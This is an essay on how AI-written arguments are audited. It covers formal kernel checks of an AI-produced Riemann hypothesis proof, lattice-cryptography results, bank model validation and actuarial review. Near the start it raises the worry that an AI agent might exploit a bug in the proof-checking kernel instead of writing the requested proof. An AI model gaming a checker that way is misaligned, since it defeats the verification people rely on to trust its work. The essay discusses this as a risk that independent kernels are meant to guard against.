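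The kernel is software and can have bugs. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding them in 2026. Some people began to worry that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the requested proof, although Breitner has not seen one try this unprompted. The usual defence is to export the proof as plain data and run it through several kernels by different programmers, who will probably not have made the same mistake. Breitner's kernel, con-leche, comes with a proof that its method cannot accept a false theorem, provided standard set theory is consistent. De Moura (2026), who created Lean, warns in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that the software used to build con-leche could still contain bugs.

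Claude wrote con-leche under Breitner's close supervision. Sutherland at MIT and Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026) both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The model that helped to write the proof therefore also helped to examine it. This would be a serious conflict of interest in a loan review, but it matters much less here because nanoda, an older kernel by a different programmer, also accepted the proof, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the run.

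The results still needed interpreting. The versions of con-leche and its sister program con-ron that came with Lean stopped without a verdict because they could not handle one construction in the proof. Another kernel reached its step limit in five files. Sutherland recognised that neither result was a rejection, then used a newer con-leche and raised the other kernel's limit, and the proof passed.

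The checking went quickly. Sutherland's computer had compiled every file by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. Nanoda then took 28 minutes and the newer con-leche just over three, on machines with dozens of processors. The following day, by which time dozens of people had compiled the code, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and proof of the original hypothesis only. Rubinstein finished his checks the same day. They also covered the generalised version, and he explained why each formal statement means what number theorists take it to mean.

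On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein had checked it by the next day, in a five-hour run through six kernels.

The audit took a day, but it relied on much longer preparation. Loeffler, Stoll and others had spent years putting the necessary definitions into Mathlib, and Breitner had worked on con-leche since the summer. The people who did the checking were number theorists who could read Lean, programmers who understood proof checkers, and mathematicians who could manage a very large computing job. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at an earlier proof of 13 million lines, his own machine ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for anything until the company lent him a bigger one.

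None of them had to understand why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein has been writing a guide for human readers, but the 265-page draft still leaves thirteen intermediate claims unproved. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something people can share and learn from, so a text nobody understands does not deserve to be called one. This is a serious complaint about what mathematics is for, but it gives no reason to doubt the theorem. People need to understand why the theorem is true if they want to adapt the argument to a new problem, but not if they only want to rely on the result.

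Understanding a proof does not guarantee that it is correct either. On the same day as Alpöge's release, Vakil (2026) posted Alessandro Masullo's draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in *Hurried Announcement*. Masullo had written it without AI. Brian Conrad, an expert whose judgement Vakil trusts, had studied the draft for months and thought it looked good so far. Torres reports that it is 940 pages long and that readers using AI models pointed out problems within hours.

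### What a proved result means in practice

A correct theorem can leave the people who depend on it unsure what to do. On 16 November 2026 Anthropic gave several cryptographers a set of results on lattice cryptography, with proofs that a computer had checked in Lean. Lattice cryptography relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions, and is meant to withstand future quantum computers. Two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use it. The main result was a quantum algorithm for some of these problems whose running time grows much more slowly with problem size than anyone had expected.

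The Lean check could not establish whether the standards were still safe, because the theorem concerns how the number of steps in an attack grows with size, and users care about the number at one particular size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old attack takes 2^n steps and a new one takes 10^300 × n². The new attack's step count grows far more slowly, but at n = 256 the old attack needs about 10^77 steps and the new one about 10^305. The new attack needs fewer steps only when n passes roughly 1,000.

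The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) interpreted the results. Its 21 cryptographers, from universities and companies, had just organised themselves amid online rumours of AI breakthroughs, as Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published two weeks after Anthropic shared the results, concluded that against the standards the new attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks that are already infeasible. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. The speed-up also appears as n, the size of each structured component, increases. Only someone who knew both the theorem and the design of the standards would have seen that the standards instead keep n at 256 and gain security by adding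 components.

The panel expects the attack to improve, and it advised users to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography at the highest security level each application can support. A day later, Ryan (2026), writing for the security firm Trail of Bits in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agreed that the results do not break lattice cryptography.

Anthropic also told the panel that it had found no better quantum attack on lattices without the special structure. No kernel can check how hard somebody searched, and a weak search would have produced the same report. The cryptographers urged AI companies to disclose what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they put into each.

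### Testing whether authors understand their work

The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, believe that AI now lets people write papers on important open questions without understanding them or being able to answer questions after a talk. For the 2027 conference, every submission must therefore include a video in which at least one author explains the work. Reviewers still judge the paper, but they can watch the video if they suspect that AI wrote the paper and that its authors could not present it properly. Submissions are public and must name their authors, who may each submit no more than five. Authors and reviewers may use AI and should disclose how they used it.

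The organisers call these rules experiments, and there are no results yet. A video seems a fairly weak test, because an author can rehearse a script and nobody can interrupt with a question. A bank could easily do better by having the officer who submits an AI-written memo answer questions about it in person. That would show whether the officer understood the memo's reasoning, though a fluent officer could still defend a bad argument.

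### From theorems to loans

Most of the warehouse memo could not be written as a Lean proof, but its central argument shows what formal checking might add. Given $3.0 million of cash and $2.0 million of payments a year, the kernel would accept that the cash covers the payments 1.5 times. It would not accept that the company will stay above the required 1.25 for ten years, because present cash implies nothing about later years. To complete the proof, the author would have to add a premise such as "cash will be at least $2.5 million in every year of the loan".

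That premise may well be false, since losing the supermarket would leave only $2.1 million. But it is now written down, so an experienced lender can ask what supports it. Park's readers caught most contradictions and missed most omissions, so a method that forces unstated assumptions to be written down could help where reviewers are weakest. A bank could do this without Lean by requiring every memo to list the assumptions its conclusion depends on. Such a list would be less reliable, because no kernel would reject the memo if its author left one out.

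The translation into formal language would need its own audit, because two credit officers may disagree about what counts as cash, whereas mathematicians had agreed on what the zeta function is long before anyone proved the hypothesis. In insurance, a computer could confirm that a price follows from an assumed accident rate, but not that the rate will hold. In medicine, it could confirm that a dose follows from a patient's weight and a dosing rule, but not that the diagnosis is right. In law, it could work out from two dates that a claim came too late, but "reasonable care" has no settled definition to formalize. Many conclusions in these fields are also probabilities. "The borrower will probably repay" could follow only within some statistical model, which the auditor would then have to judge.

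Outsiders usually can't repeat the work either. Sutherland published the files and commands for his checks, so nobody had to take his word for them. But a bank can't publish a customer's accounts, and a hospital can't publish a patient's record. People who rely on an audit in these fields have to trust the auditor, so they need to know who that person is, who pays them and how often they have caught errors before.

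## Bank model validators

Large US banks employ *model validators* to find faults in models their colleagues built, such as those that estimate how many borrowers will default or how much a portfolio could lose in a day. Regulators created much of the demand for this work. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on credit scoring models in 1997 and on model validation in 2000. The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, also covered how banks build, use and govern models. Banks spent heavily on validation cycles, documentation and model risk teams as a result, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

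### What the 2011 guidance asked for

Effective challenge, the central idea of SR 11-7, depended on validators' incentives, competence and influence. Validators had the right incentives if they had no stake in whether the model passed and the bank paid them for careful, critical reviews. Competence meant technical skill and familiarity with the business that used the model. Influence meant that the bank acted on their objections. As evidence of this, the regulators suggested looking for cases in which a bank had changed a model after validation, which are harder to fake than an organisation chart.

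The regulators did not want banks to leave this work to a model's users, who are less likely to question a result that benefits them.

Validation had three parts, illustrated here with a model that forecasts loan defaults. To assess the design's *conceptual soundness*, a validator might ask why the model considers a borrower's income but not debts, compare the method with alternatives, and change the inputs slightly to see whether the forecast jumps. In *ongoing monitoring*, the validator checks that the incoming data are still accurate and that the bank has not started lending to a different kind of customer. *Outcomes analysis* compares forecasts with results. If the model predicts 100 defaults among 5,000 borrowers and 160 occur, chance is unlikely to explain the difference unless something like a recession hit many borrowers at once. The validator then has to find out whether the model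 left out something important.

If validation revealed significant flaws, the regulators expected the bank to forbid or tightly restrict the model's use until the flaws were fixed, and to reject the model if they could not be fixed.

### The London Whale

Nine months after the regulators issued SR 11-7, JPMorgan Chase approved a flawed model even though it had a separate model review group. The bank's Chief Investment Office held very large positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. One of its traders, Bruno Iksil, became known as the London Whale because the positions were so large. They lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012.

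The office tracked its risk with *value at risk* (VaR), which here means the amount that losses should stay below on 95 of every 100 trading days. It exceeded its VaR limit four days in a row in January 2012, according to the teaching case *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*. On 30 January it switched to a new model, and its reported VaR immediately fell by about half.

An error in a spreadsheet probably explains part of the fall. The model used the volatility of market rates, which is roughly the typical size of their daily changes. Its developer meant to divide each change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 100 to 102, dividing the change of 2 by the average, 101, gives 1.98%, while dividing it by the sum, 202, gives 0.99%. Because the sum is always twice the average, the error halved every change it affected and the volatility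 calculated from those changes.

In a simple model, VaR is proportional to volatility, so a true VaR of $33 million would appear as $16.5 million. The effect on JPMorgan's own figure is less certain because the new model also used a different method from the old one, and a task force of the bank's managers could not tell whether the error affected every instrument. The task force, which reported in January 2013, blamed operational errors in the model for masking the losses, according to GlobalCapital's *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan*.

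The bank's Model Review Group missed the faulty formula but had seen reasons to look harder. The task force found that the reviewers knew staff were copying data between spreadsheets by hand, and considered this prone to error. They approved the model anyway, with a plan for the office to automate the process. Their *back-testing*, a comparison of the model's forecasts with actual results, covered only some of the trading days in a two-month period, because the developer told them the office lacked the data for a longer one.

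A short test can easily miss an error of this size. Suppose daily gains and losses follow a bell curve and the reported VaR is half the correct figure. Losses would then exceed it on about one day in five instead of one in twenty. Over a year of 250 trading days, this means about 51 breaches instead of 12 or 13, which would be hard to overlook. But a ten-day test would have a 36% chance of showing one breach or none, which would look normal.

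The gap between the old and new models was another warning to the reviewers. SR 11-7 called for banks to investigate such discrepancies, although it noted that they do not necessarily mean the new model is wrong. Some of the traders already believed that the old model exaggerated their risk, which gave them an explanation for the lower estimate. This resembles the confirmation bias of the freelancers in Recchia's experiment, except that the traders also stood to gain from the lower estimate.

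The breached limit made approval urgent. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried under pressure, which may have made them more willing to overlook operational flaws. A Senate subcommittee, quoted in Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, also criticised the bank for letting the developer run the model himself, at the portfolio manager's request, with untested components and data uploaded by hand each day. The developer worked for the traders and had never built a VaR model before, but neither fact broke the bank's policy. Some of the office's risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge it.

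Forensic Legibility, an anonymous website of case studies, argues that the reviewers asked whether the method was defensible but gave too little weight to the fact that it was proposed by the office whose positions it would make look safer. This is plausible, but even a suspicious reviewer would have had to open the spreadsheet and check the formula to find the error. A correct VaR might not have prevented the loss either, because the traders and their managers disregarded several other risk limits that quarter.

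### The 2026 guidance

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2. They kept effective challenge and the three parts of validation but gave banks much more freedom in how to apply them.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant to | Banks with $1 billion or more in assets | Banks with more than $30 billion |
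| What counts as a model | Methods that use theories and assumptions to turn data into quantitative estimates | Only complex methods of this kind, excluding simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules |
| How often to review a model | At least once a year | Depends on the model, its use and practical constraints |
| Independence of validators | Detailed advice on reporting lines, pay and authority | Enough to stay objective; the rigour of the review matters more than the organisation chart |

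The bank should still put most effort into its most important models. Federal Reserve guidance now calls this importance *materiality*, which combines a model's purpose with its exposure, meaning how much the bank's decisions depend on it. If the bank judges a model immaterial, it may do little more than list it and monitor its performance. The regulators also want banks to consider the combined risk of models that share data or assumptions. If the rules applied to the system that wrote the warehouse memo, its materiality would depend on more than that one $14 million loan, which might be unimportant to a large bank. A system that drafts every business loan memo and tends to overlook expiring contracts puts the whole loan book at risk.

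The guidance is not enforceable. It states that failing to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism", although regulators may still act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or unsafe practices. Validators may lose some influence, because the warning they could give a reluctant manager under the old guidance, that examiners would object, now carries less weight. The senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has since cited growing risks from AI in asking regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

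The London Whale case partly supports the regulators' view that organisational structure is not enough, since JPMorgan's reviewers were separate from the traders and still missed the error. It also shows the danger if banks took the new, shorter guidance as permission to do less. SR 11-7 warned specifically about user-built spreadsheets and asked banks to verify their models' code. Orrick notes that the new guidance no longer discusses code verification in detail. JPMorgan's VaR model would still count as a model today, but a validator who treated its spreadsheet as "simple arithmetic" might never look at the formula.

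### Rules for AI that writes text

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which includes systems that write text, and *agentic* AI, which can take actions by itself, because the regulators consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". They said a bank's general risk management should determine the controls for such tools. The older guidance would not have covered the warehouse memo's argument either, because it defined a model by its quantitative output. It did call for a rigorous control process for methods that were more qualitative, but gave no details. An opinion article in American Banker argues that the exclusion does not excuse banks from governing these systems.

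In November 2026 the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026), a framework for its examiners that staff prepared with the help of AI. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new name for what it previously called artificial intelligence. The framework has sixteen components, including testing, human oversight, data, suppliers and independent challenge. It sets no expectations for banks.

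The framework suggests classifying systems by the possible consequences of failure, how much decision-making is handed to them and how much human oversight they have, instead of by technical sophistication. A simple program that can initiate payments may be riskier than an advanced one that only helps staff draft internal documents. A bank would be wrong to use this example to classify its memo-writing system as low-risk if the loan committee nearly always followed the memo's recommendation, because the system would then in effect be deciding who gets a loan.

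Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) says that some principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for these systems. Banks may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of validation because the systems change quickly, can give different answers to the same question and often come from suppliers who keep updating them. The paper does not explain how a validator should judge a 40-page argument.

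State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for AI examinations in September, Pape reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). The federal agencies excluded agentic AI from their guidance during the year, but state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction, according to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026).

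Britain's and Canada's rules on model risk cover more than the American ones. Both countries had earlier guidance similar to SR 11-7, according to MathWorks, which sells modelling software. Britain's current policy, SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate their required capital. Its definition of a model allows qualitative output, so it can plausibly include a system that writes credit memos. The policy also requires a bank to make a named senior manager responsible for model risk. Canada's revised guideline, E-23, is due to take effect in May 2027. It explicitly includes AI methods and applies to insurers as well as banks. The American rules give a bank the least reason of the three to send the AI system that wrote the warehouse memo to its validators.

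### The people who do the work

Reliable public figures on validators are too scarce to say how many models a typical validator covers, what the job pays, or how many posts are vacant. Official US employment statistics do not count validators separately from other financial specialists, and neither version of the US guidance sets a minimum team size, a required qualification, or a number of hours for a validation. Individual banks know these numbers, but a bank's own account of its staffing would be weak evidence about the occupation as a whole.

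Regulators have asked validators for technical knowledge and modelling skill since 2011, and SR 11-7 also called for familiarity with the line of business. In practice this favours people trained in statistics, mathematics or economics who have also learned how a bank lends or trades. Validators don't need a licence, unlike actuaries who sign certain statutory opinions.

Under the 2026 guidance, banks may also hire outside firms, as long as they oversee the firms' work and make it part of their own risk management. Banks should also validate models they buy, even though a supplier may refuse to reveal the code, data or method. Banks that rent a language model face the same limits on what they can inspect.

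How often validators should revisit a model has been disputed. Before SR 26-2 appeared, the OCC told community banks that they did not need to validate models every year (*OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks*). It wanted to correct earlier misinterpretations of the guidance. Validating less often saves money on a stable model but is poorly suited to an AI system that its supplier may change several times a year.

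Regulators' own staff may also lack the necessary skills. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a lobby group, urged the US government to close gaps in AI knowledge among banking agency staff, saying this would relieve "ungrounded concerns" about AI. The group wants lighter supervision, so there is reason for some caution about how it describes those concerns. But examiners who don't understand the systems could just as easily worry too little.

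There is even less public evidence about what validators think of language models. In *The do-it-all machine*, Xiao (April 2026) described banks as racing to understand the risks of multi-purpose bots. That suggests the banks' methods were still unsettled, but it does not show whether validators think they can judge a machine's argument.

### From models to single arguments

Validators ask which assumptions in a model's design matter most, what evidence supports them and whether another approach would lead to a different result. Auditors could ask almost the same questions about an argument. They could also use *sensitivity analysis*, which means changing inputs to see how the output responds.

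If the company's cash in the warehouse memo falls by 10%, from $3.0 million to $2.7 million a year, it still covers the $2.0 million of payments 1.35 times. If payments instead rise by 10%, to $2.2 million, the original cash covers them 1.36 times. Both results pass the bank's minimum of 1.25, but if both changes happen together, coverage falls to 1.23 and the loan fails the test. SR 11-7 recommended changing several inputs at once because such combinations can be hard to see. Removing the relationship manager's email and rerunning the system is a similar experiment, so validators may find it easier to learn than people who mainly read documents for work.

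*Benchmarking*, or comparing a model with an alternative, could work too. A second analyst could read the loan file and write a short recommendation before seeing the memo. If the analyst mentioned the supermarket contract and the memo didn't, the bank would have found the missing premise. Another AI system could do this more cheaply, but two systems with similar training might overlook the same contract. SR 11-7 warned that a close match with a benchmark can give a bank false comfort.

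Outcomes analysis does not work for a one-off argument. The Federal Reserve and OCC say the purpose of back-testing is "to test the model, not individual forecast values". A validator can compare 5,000 default forecasts with 5,000 results, but the warehouse loan will produce only one result, perhaps ten years from now. Even if the borrower repays, that may only be because the supermarket unexpectedly renewed its contract. For models that forecast far ahead, SR 11-7 suggested adding early-warning measures. A bank could count missed payments in the first year across all loans with AI-written memos, but that would also test the system rather than any particular memo.

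This is a large loss, because outcomes analysis lets validators find errors they did not think to look for. A year of results would probably have exposed JPMorgan's halved volatility even if nobody had opened the spreadsheet. A reviewer of a single argument has to find the flaw by examining the argument and its sources. The experiments with lay readers and specialists suggest that people often fail at this, especially when the flaw is an omission.

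Time is another obstacle. A conventional credit model applies the same method to thousands of borrowers, so one validation supports thousands of decisions. An AI system may make a different argument for each borrower. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank has ten validators who each work 1,600 hours a year, for a total of 16,000 hours. If a validation takes 400 hours, they can examine 40 models. If they review every one of the 4,000 loan memos that the bank's AI system writes each year, they have four hours for each memo and no time to validate models. If they gave 20 hours to each of the 400 largest loans, they would have half their time left for models but would not read the other 3,600 memos.

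The bank can sensibly choose by materiality, provided it does not consider only loan size. Also sampling smaller loans at random would show whether the system repeats the same kind of mistake, which is the combined risk that banks should consider under SR 26-2.

The authority to stop a decision also carries over, and may be easier to use on one loan than on a model that a whole department depends on. But a relationship manager who has promised the customer an answer by Friday can put a reviewer under the same kind of pressure as JPMorgan's traders did. The approval of the VaR model suggests that when a reviewer finds that a process is prone to error, the bank should fix or test it before relying on the result, instead of approving it with a promise to fix it later.

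Regulators have judged validators' work by the quality of documentation, the problems they raise and the changes that follow, none of which shows how many errors they missed. A bank could find out by planting errors, such as a formula that divides by a sum instead of an average, in copies of working models and counting how many its validators catch. Neither SR 11-7 nor SR 26-2 includes such a test.

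## Actuaries and the review of insurance models

Bank validators report to their employer, but many actuaries also sign opinions in their own names for outsiders to rely on. For instance, when a US insurer files its annual statement with regulators, an actuary gives an opinion on its *reserves*, the money set aside for future claims. That opinion depends on a long argument about how often people will claim and how much each claim will cost, and it may take years to find out whether the argument was right.

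### How someone qualifies to sign

The US had 33,600 actuary jobs in 2024, with median pay of $125,770, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Actuaries*. Candidates must pass a series of exams, and most fail any given attempt. In the Society of Actuaries' *May 2026 Examination Results* (2026), 873 of 1,952 candidates (44.7%) passed Exam P, an early exam on probability. Candidates for ASTAM, an advanced exam, have usually passed several others, yet their pass rate was almost the same, at 44.3%, in the Society's *October 2025 Examination Results* (2026). Someone with a constant 45% chance of passing would need 2.2 attempts per exam on average. Becoming an associate, the lower of the two main grades, can take up to seven years, and becoming a fellow typically takes several more, according to the careers website Truity.

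Actuaries need experience as well as exams before they can issue professional opinions under US standards. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Qualification Standards for Actuaries Issuing Statements of Actuarial Opinion* (2021) apply whenever an actuary gives a professional opinion that a client or employer is meant to rely on. The actuary needs a recognised credential, three years of responsible experience, and knowledge of the relevant US law. Associates also need three years of work on the subject of the opinion, reviewed by someone already qualified to sign such opinions. Fellows can substitute relevant study or one year of reviewed work, except for opinions on insurers' annual statements, which require three years of reviewed work from everyone.

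Actuaries must then complete 30 hours of relevant education every year, including at least one hour on bias in data, assumptions, algorithms or models. An actuary who completes only 27 hours cannot sign opinions the next year until they complete the other three.

The experience of having one's work reviewed is probably the part of an actuary's training most relevant to a reasoning auditor. Exams mainly show that a candidate can solve problems, which is a different skill from finding the flaw in someone else's solution. The freelancers in Recchia's experiment had never spent years having an expert correct their checks.

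Two actuaries may also sign an opinion together if their combined qualifications cover everything in it. A bank could apply the same rule to the warehouse memo by having an experienced lender and an AI evaluator both sign the audit.

### Rules for models and reports

The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56* (ASOP 56), in effect since October 2020, contains the main US rules on models for actuaries. Unlike the 2011 bank guidance, it counts representations built from non-quantitative concepts as models, and a model's output may be qualitative. An actuary who relied on an AI-written argument could therefore plausibly have to follow the standard.

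Under ASOP 56, actuaries should understand a model's purpose, its known weaknesses and which inputs affect the result most. If they rely on someone else's model and cannot see how it works, they should say so and still try to learn its general operation, sensitivities and limitations. Learning these would be harder with a language model, because a supplier's one-page description of how such systems produce text would not explain why one of them left out the supermarket contract.

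Actuaries should also judge assumptions together, because several that are each slightly optimistic can combine to produce an unreasonable result. Suppose an insurer estimates what it will pay in claims by multiplying the number of claims by their average cost and by a factor for inflation. If each figure is 5% too low, the estimate is about 14% too low (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857).

The standard is less demanding about independent review. An actuary "may consider" asking another qualified professional to look at the model, depending on its nature and complexity.

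The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 41* (2010), or ASOP 41, sets rules for reporting. A report should name the responsible actuary and set out the data, methods and assumptions clearly enough for another actuary in the same field to appraise the work. It should also disclose conflicts of interest and include any necessary cautions about uncertainty.

If an actuary does not state in the report who chose an important assumption, the actuary is responsible for it. An actuary who thinks someone else's assumption is significantly unreasonable must disclose this. Actuaries who cannot judge an assumption without a lot of extra work, or are not qualified to judge it, should say so.

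A loan officer who signed the warehouse memo under these rules would be responsible for the assumption that the supermarket's $0.9 million will keep coming in, even though the AI system never wrote it down. The officer would have a strong reason to look for unstated assumptions, but the rules include no method for finding them.

Under ASOP 41, the actuary also gives the date up to which the report takes account of information, and discloses important events between that date and publication if it is impractical to revise the report. For example, after the analysis is finished but before the loan committee meets, the supermarket might announce that it is leaving. The board is revising the standard and approved a third draft for comment in early 2026, according to the American Academy of Actuaries' *ASB Approves a Third Exposure Draft of a Proposed Revision* (2026).

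### Discipline and advice

A US actuary who breaks the profession's code may face a complaint to the Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline. The board investigates and can recommend a penalty, but only the professional bodies to which the actuary belongs can impose one. In 2025 the board received 19 new complaint cases and closed nine, according to its *Annual Summary of Activities* (2026). It dismissed six of the nine (five with guidance), counselled one actuary and recommended discipline in the other two.

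From 1992 to 2025, the board completed 716 cases, excluding requests for advice, and recommended discipline in 61, fewer than two a year. This could mean that actuaries rarely do bad work or that few people recognise it. Complaints are a poor way to detect errors in technical arguments because the clients who rely on an argument often can't tell when it is wrong.

The board mostly gives confidential advice. Actuaries made 114 requests for guidance in 2025, and some of their questions would be familiar to anyone asked to approve an AI-written memo. They asked about using AI tools in calculations, signing an opinion when somebody else had done most of the work, and dealing with managers who changed their assumptions or pressed them to sign defective filings. JPMorgan's model reviewers could have benefited from such advice.

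### The reserve at Equitable Life

The Equitable Life Assurance Society, a British insurer, came close to collapse in 2000 after its senior actuaries relied on a questionable legal assumption. From the 1950s to 1988 it had sold pension policies with a guaranteed annuity rate, the rate at which a customer's savings turn into an income for life. At a rate of 10%, for example, savings of £100,000 provide £10,000 a year.

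For decades the market rate was higher than the guaranteed one, so the guarantees cost nothing. Market rates fell below the guarantees briefly in late 1993 and again from 1995. Equitable responded by cutting the final bonus of customers who used the guarantee. Penrose, in *The Equitable Life Inquiry*, quotes an example that the appointed actuary, Chris Headdon, sent to directors in September 1998. A customer has a policy worth £100,000, made up of £80,000 that is guaranteed and a £20,000 final bonus, with a guaranteed rate of 10%.

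The customer might expect £10,000 a year. But if the market rate was 9%, Equitable reduced the bonus to £10,000 and paid 10% of the resulting £90,000 total. That came to £9,000, the same as the market rate would have paid on the full £100,000. If the market rate was 7.5%, the customer got £8,000, which was 10% of the guaranteed part alone.

Headdon argued that paying more would be unfair to customers without guarantees, who would bear the cost. This was a serious argument about fairness, but it didn't settle whether Equitable could legally cut the bonus. That month he told directors that applying the guarantees to customers' full savings could cost about £1.5 billion. He planned to reserve only around £100 million because he assumed Equitable could keep cutting the bonus.

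This reserve barely allowed for the possibility that a court would disagree. If, for illustration, Equitable had a one-in-five chance of losing, the average cost would have been about £380 million (0.2 × £1.5 billion + 0.8 × £100 million). That is nearly four times the planned reserve, and even a reserve of £380 million would have fallen far short if the company lost. The executives sought legal advice, but Penrose found that they chose the reading of the contracts that suited them best and merely recorded their solicitors' tentative warnings.

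On 20 July 2000 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled the bonus cuts unlawful. Equitable looked for a buyer and closed to new customers on 8 December (Rugland, 2002). About 800,000 people lost money, according to the news report *Former Equitable chief hits out at Penrose conclusions*, in which Headdon blamed the ruling for the crisis. The ruling was the immediate cause, but according to a minister's summary of the inquiry in Hansard (2004), the record of parliamentary debates, Equitable's own bonus policy had already weakened it.

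### Why nobody stopped it

The actuary Andrew Soundy raised the problem in November 1993, almost seven years before the ruling, when he wrote to Roy Ranson, Equitable's chief executive, that customters might think the company's approach underhand. He later suggested that only the customers who held the guarantees should bear their cost. Headdon, then responsible for valuation, opposed him, and Soundy failed to persuade the two more senior men. By September 1998 Headdon expected the actuarial staff to support the company's policy without question.

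Ranson was also the *appointed actuary*, a role that every British life insurer had to fill. The appointed actuary valued the company's obligations and was supposed to warn the regulators if something was wrong. Ranson held both jobs for more than six years, so he would have had to warn the regulators about his own management. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman criticised the regulators for allowing this and called their supervision before July 1998 "passive, reactive, and complacent".

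No one outside the company had to check the appointed actuary's figures either. The *Morris Review of the Actuarial Profession* (Morris, 2005) explains that the actuary personally certified the insurer's liabilities, that the auditors did not cover them, and that the rules did not require another actuary to review them. Government actuaries questioned Equitable's managers but did not follow up properly. A rule of professional conduct prevented actuaries from criticising fellow appointed actuaries. According to The Independent, Equitable's non-executive directors faced a small group of executives who did not welcome interference.

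Equitable therefore had people who could see the problem. Soundy had the knowledge but not the authority to change the policy, and those who had the authority either did not use it or were defending their own decision. An auditor who checked only the arithmetic in Headdon's example would also have approved it, because every figure follows from the premises. The doubtful premise was legal, and Penrose criticised actuaries for sometimes deciding questions of law themselves.

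### What changed in Britain

The government asked Morris to review the whole profession. He concluded that self-regulation had failed to protect the public. Standards were weak or ambiguous, outsiders thought commercial interests had influenced them, and nobody actively checked whether actuaries complied.

The market provided little discipline either. Many clients admitted that they neither examined actuarial advice nor had anyone else examine it, and they put fewer than 10% of contracts out to tender each year. Morris also thought that clients had wanted certainty about the future and that actuaries had often appeared to provide it.

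He rejected a dedicated state regulator as too expensive for only 4,500 fully qualified practising actuaries. Instead, he recommended that the profession continue to regulate itself, overseen by the Financial Reporting Council, an independent body that already oversaw accountants. The Professional Oversight Board's *The Actuarial Profession's progress in implementing the recommendations* (2006) describes how one of the council's boards took over this oversight in April 2006, and how a new Board for Actuarial Standards became responsible for technical standards.

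The financial regulator had already abolished the appointed actuary role in December 2004. It also required life insurers' auditors to take advice from a separate *reviewing actuary*, so that a second expert examined the valuation. In the same month the profession introduced peer review for actuaries advising pension schemes, but the reviewer did not have to be independent. Morris wanted independent experts to examine this advice as well, through the regulator's supervision, audits or outside peer review.

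Life insurance and pensions also had *reserved roles*, which only actuaries could hold. Morris wanted to keep these for now, because nobody else was as good at valuing obligations decades ahead. But he saw no reason for a permanent monopoly if others acquired the skill. For insurers of cars, homes and businesses, he suggested that the regulator consider requiring advice from an approved person, who need not be an actuary.

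A profession of reasoning auditors would also have to decide whether to reserve some roles for its members. Doing so would keep out unqualified people, but could also exclude experienced lenders or physicians before anyone knows who is best at the work.

### A shared review team for US regulators

A small team at the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which supports US state regulators, is the closest thing insurance has to a public service for auditing technical arguments. Many insurers set prices with *predictive models*, which estimate from data how much a customer is likely to claim. State regulators may have to judge hundreds of pages of documentation for such a model, and the NAIC team can review it for them.

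NAIC's *Increasing Speed to Market* (2022) lists five specialists and an administrator on the team in April 2022. All five specialists had actuarial credentials, and two also had a credential in predictive analytics. The team writes a technical report, checks that the model can be understood from its documentation, and points out matters for the state to examine. It does not recommend that the state accept or reject the model.

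In a draft manual for the service, NAIC (2025) explains how staff ration their time:

- They reply to a request within two business days, with a date by which they can finish the review.
- They mostly limit their work to the 20 largest insurance groups and to suppliers operating in at least ten states.
- Each state may submit no more than two new models a month.
- They keep at least four places a month open for states with short legal deadlines.
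- They reserve two further places per model for checking the insurer's answers to objections, and aim to review those answers within 30 days.

The manual doesn't give the number of reviews per year, but the limits it sets suggest that demand exceeds what the staff can handle. Each model can need three reviews before the questions are settled. According to the manual, insisting on complete documentation from the start should save one report per filing, so missing information is evidently a common problem.

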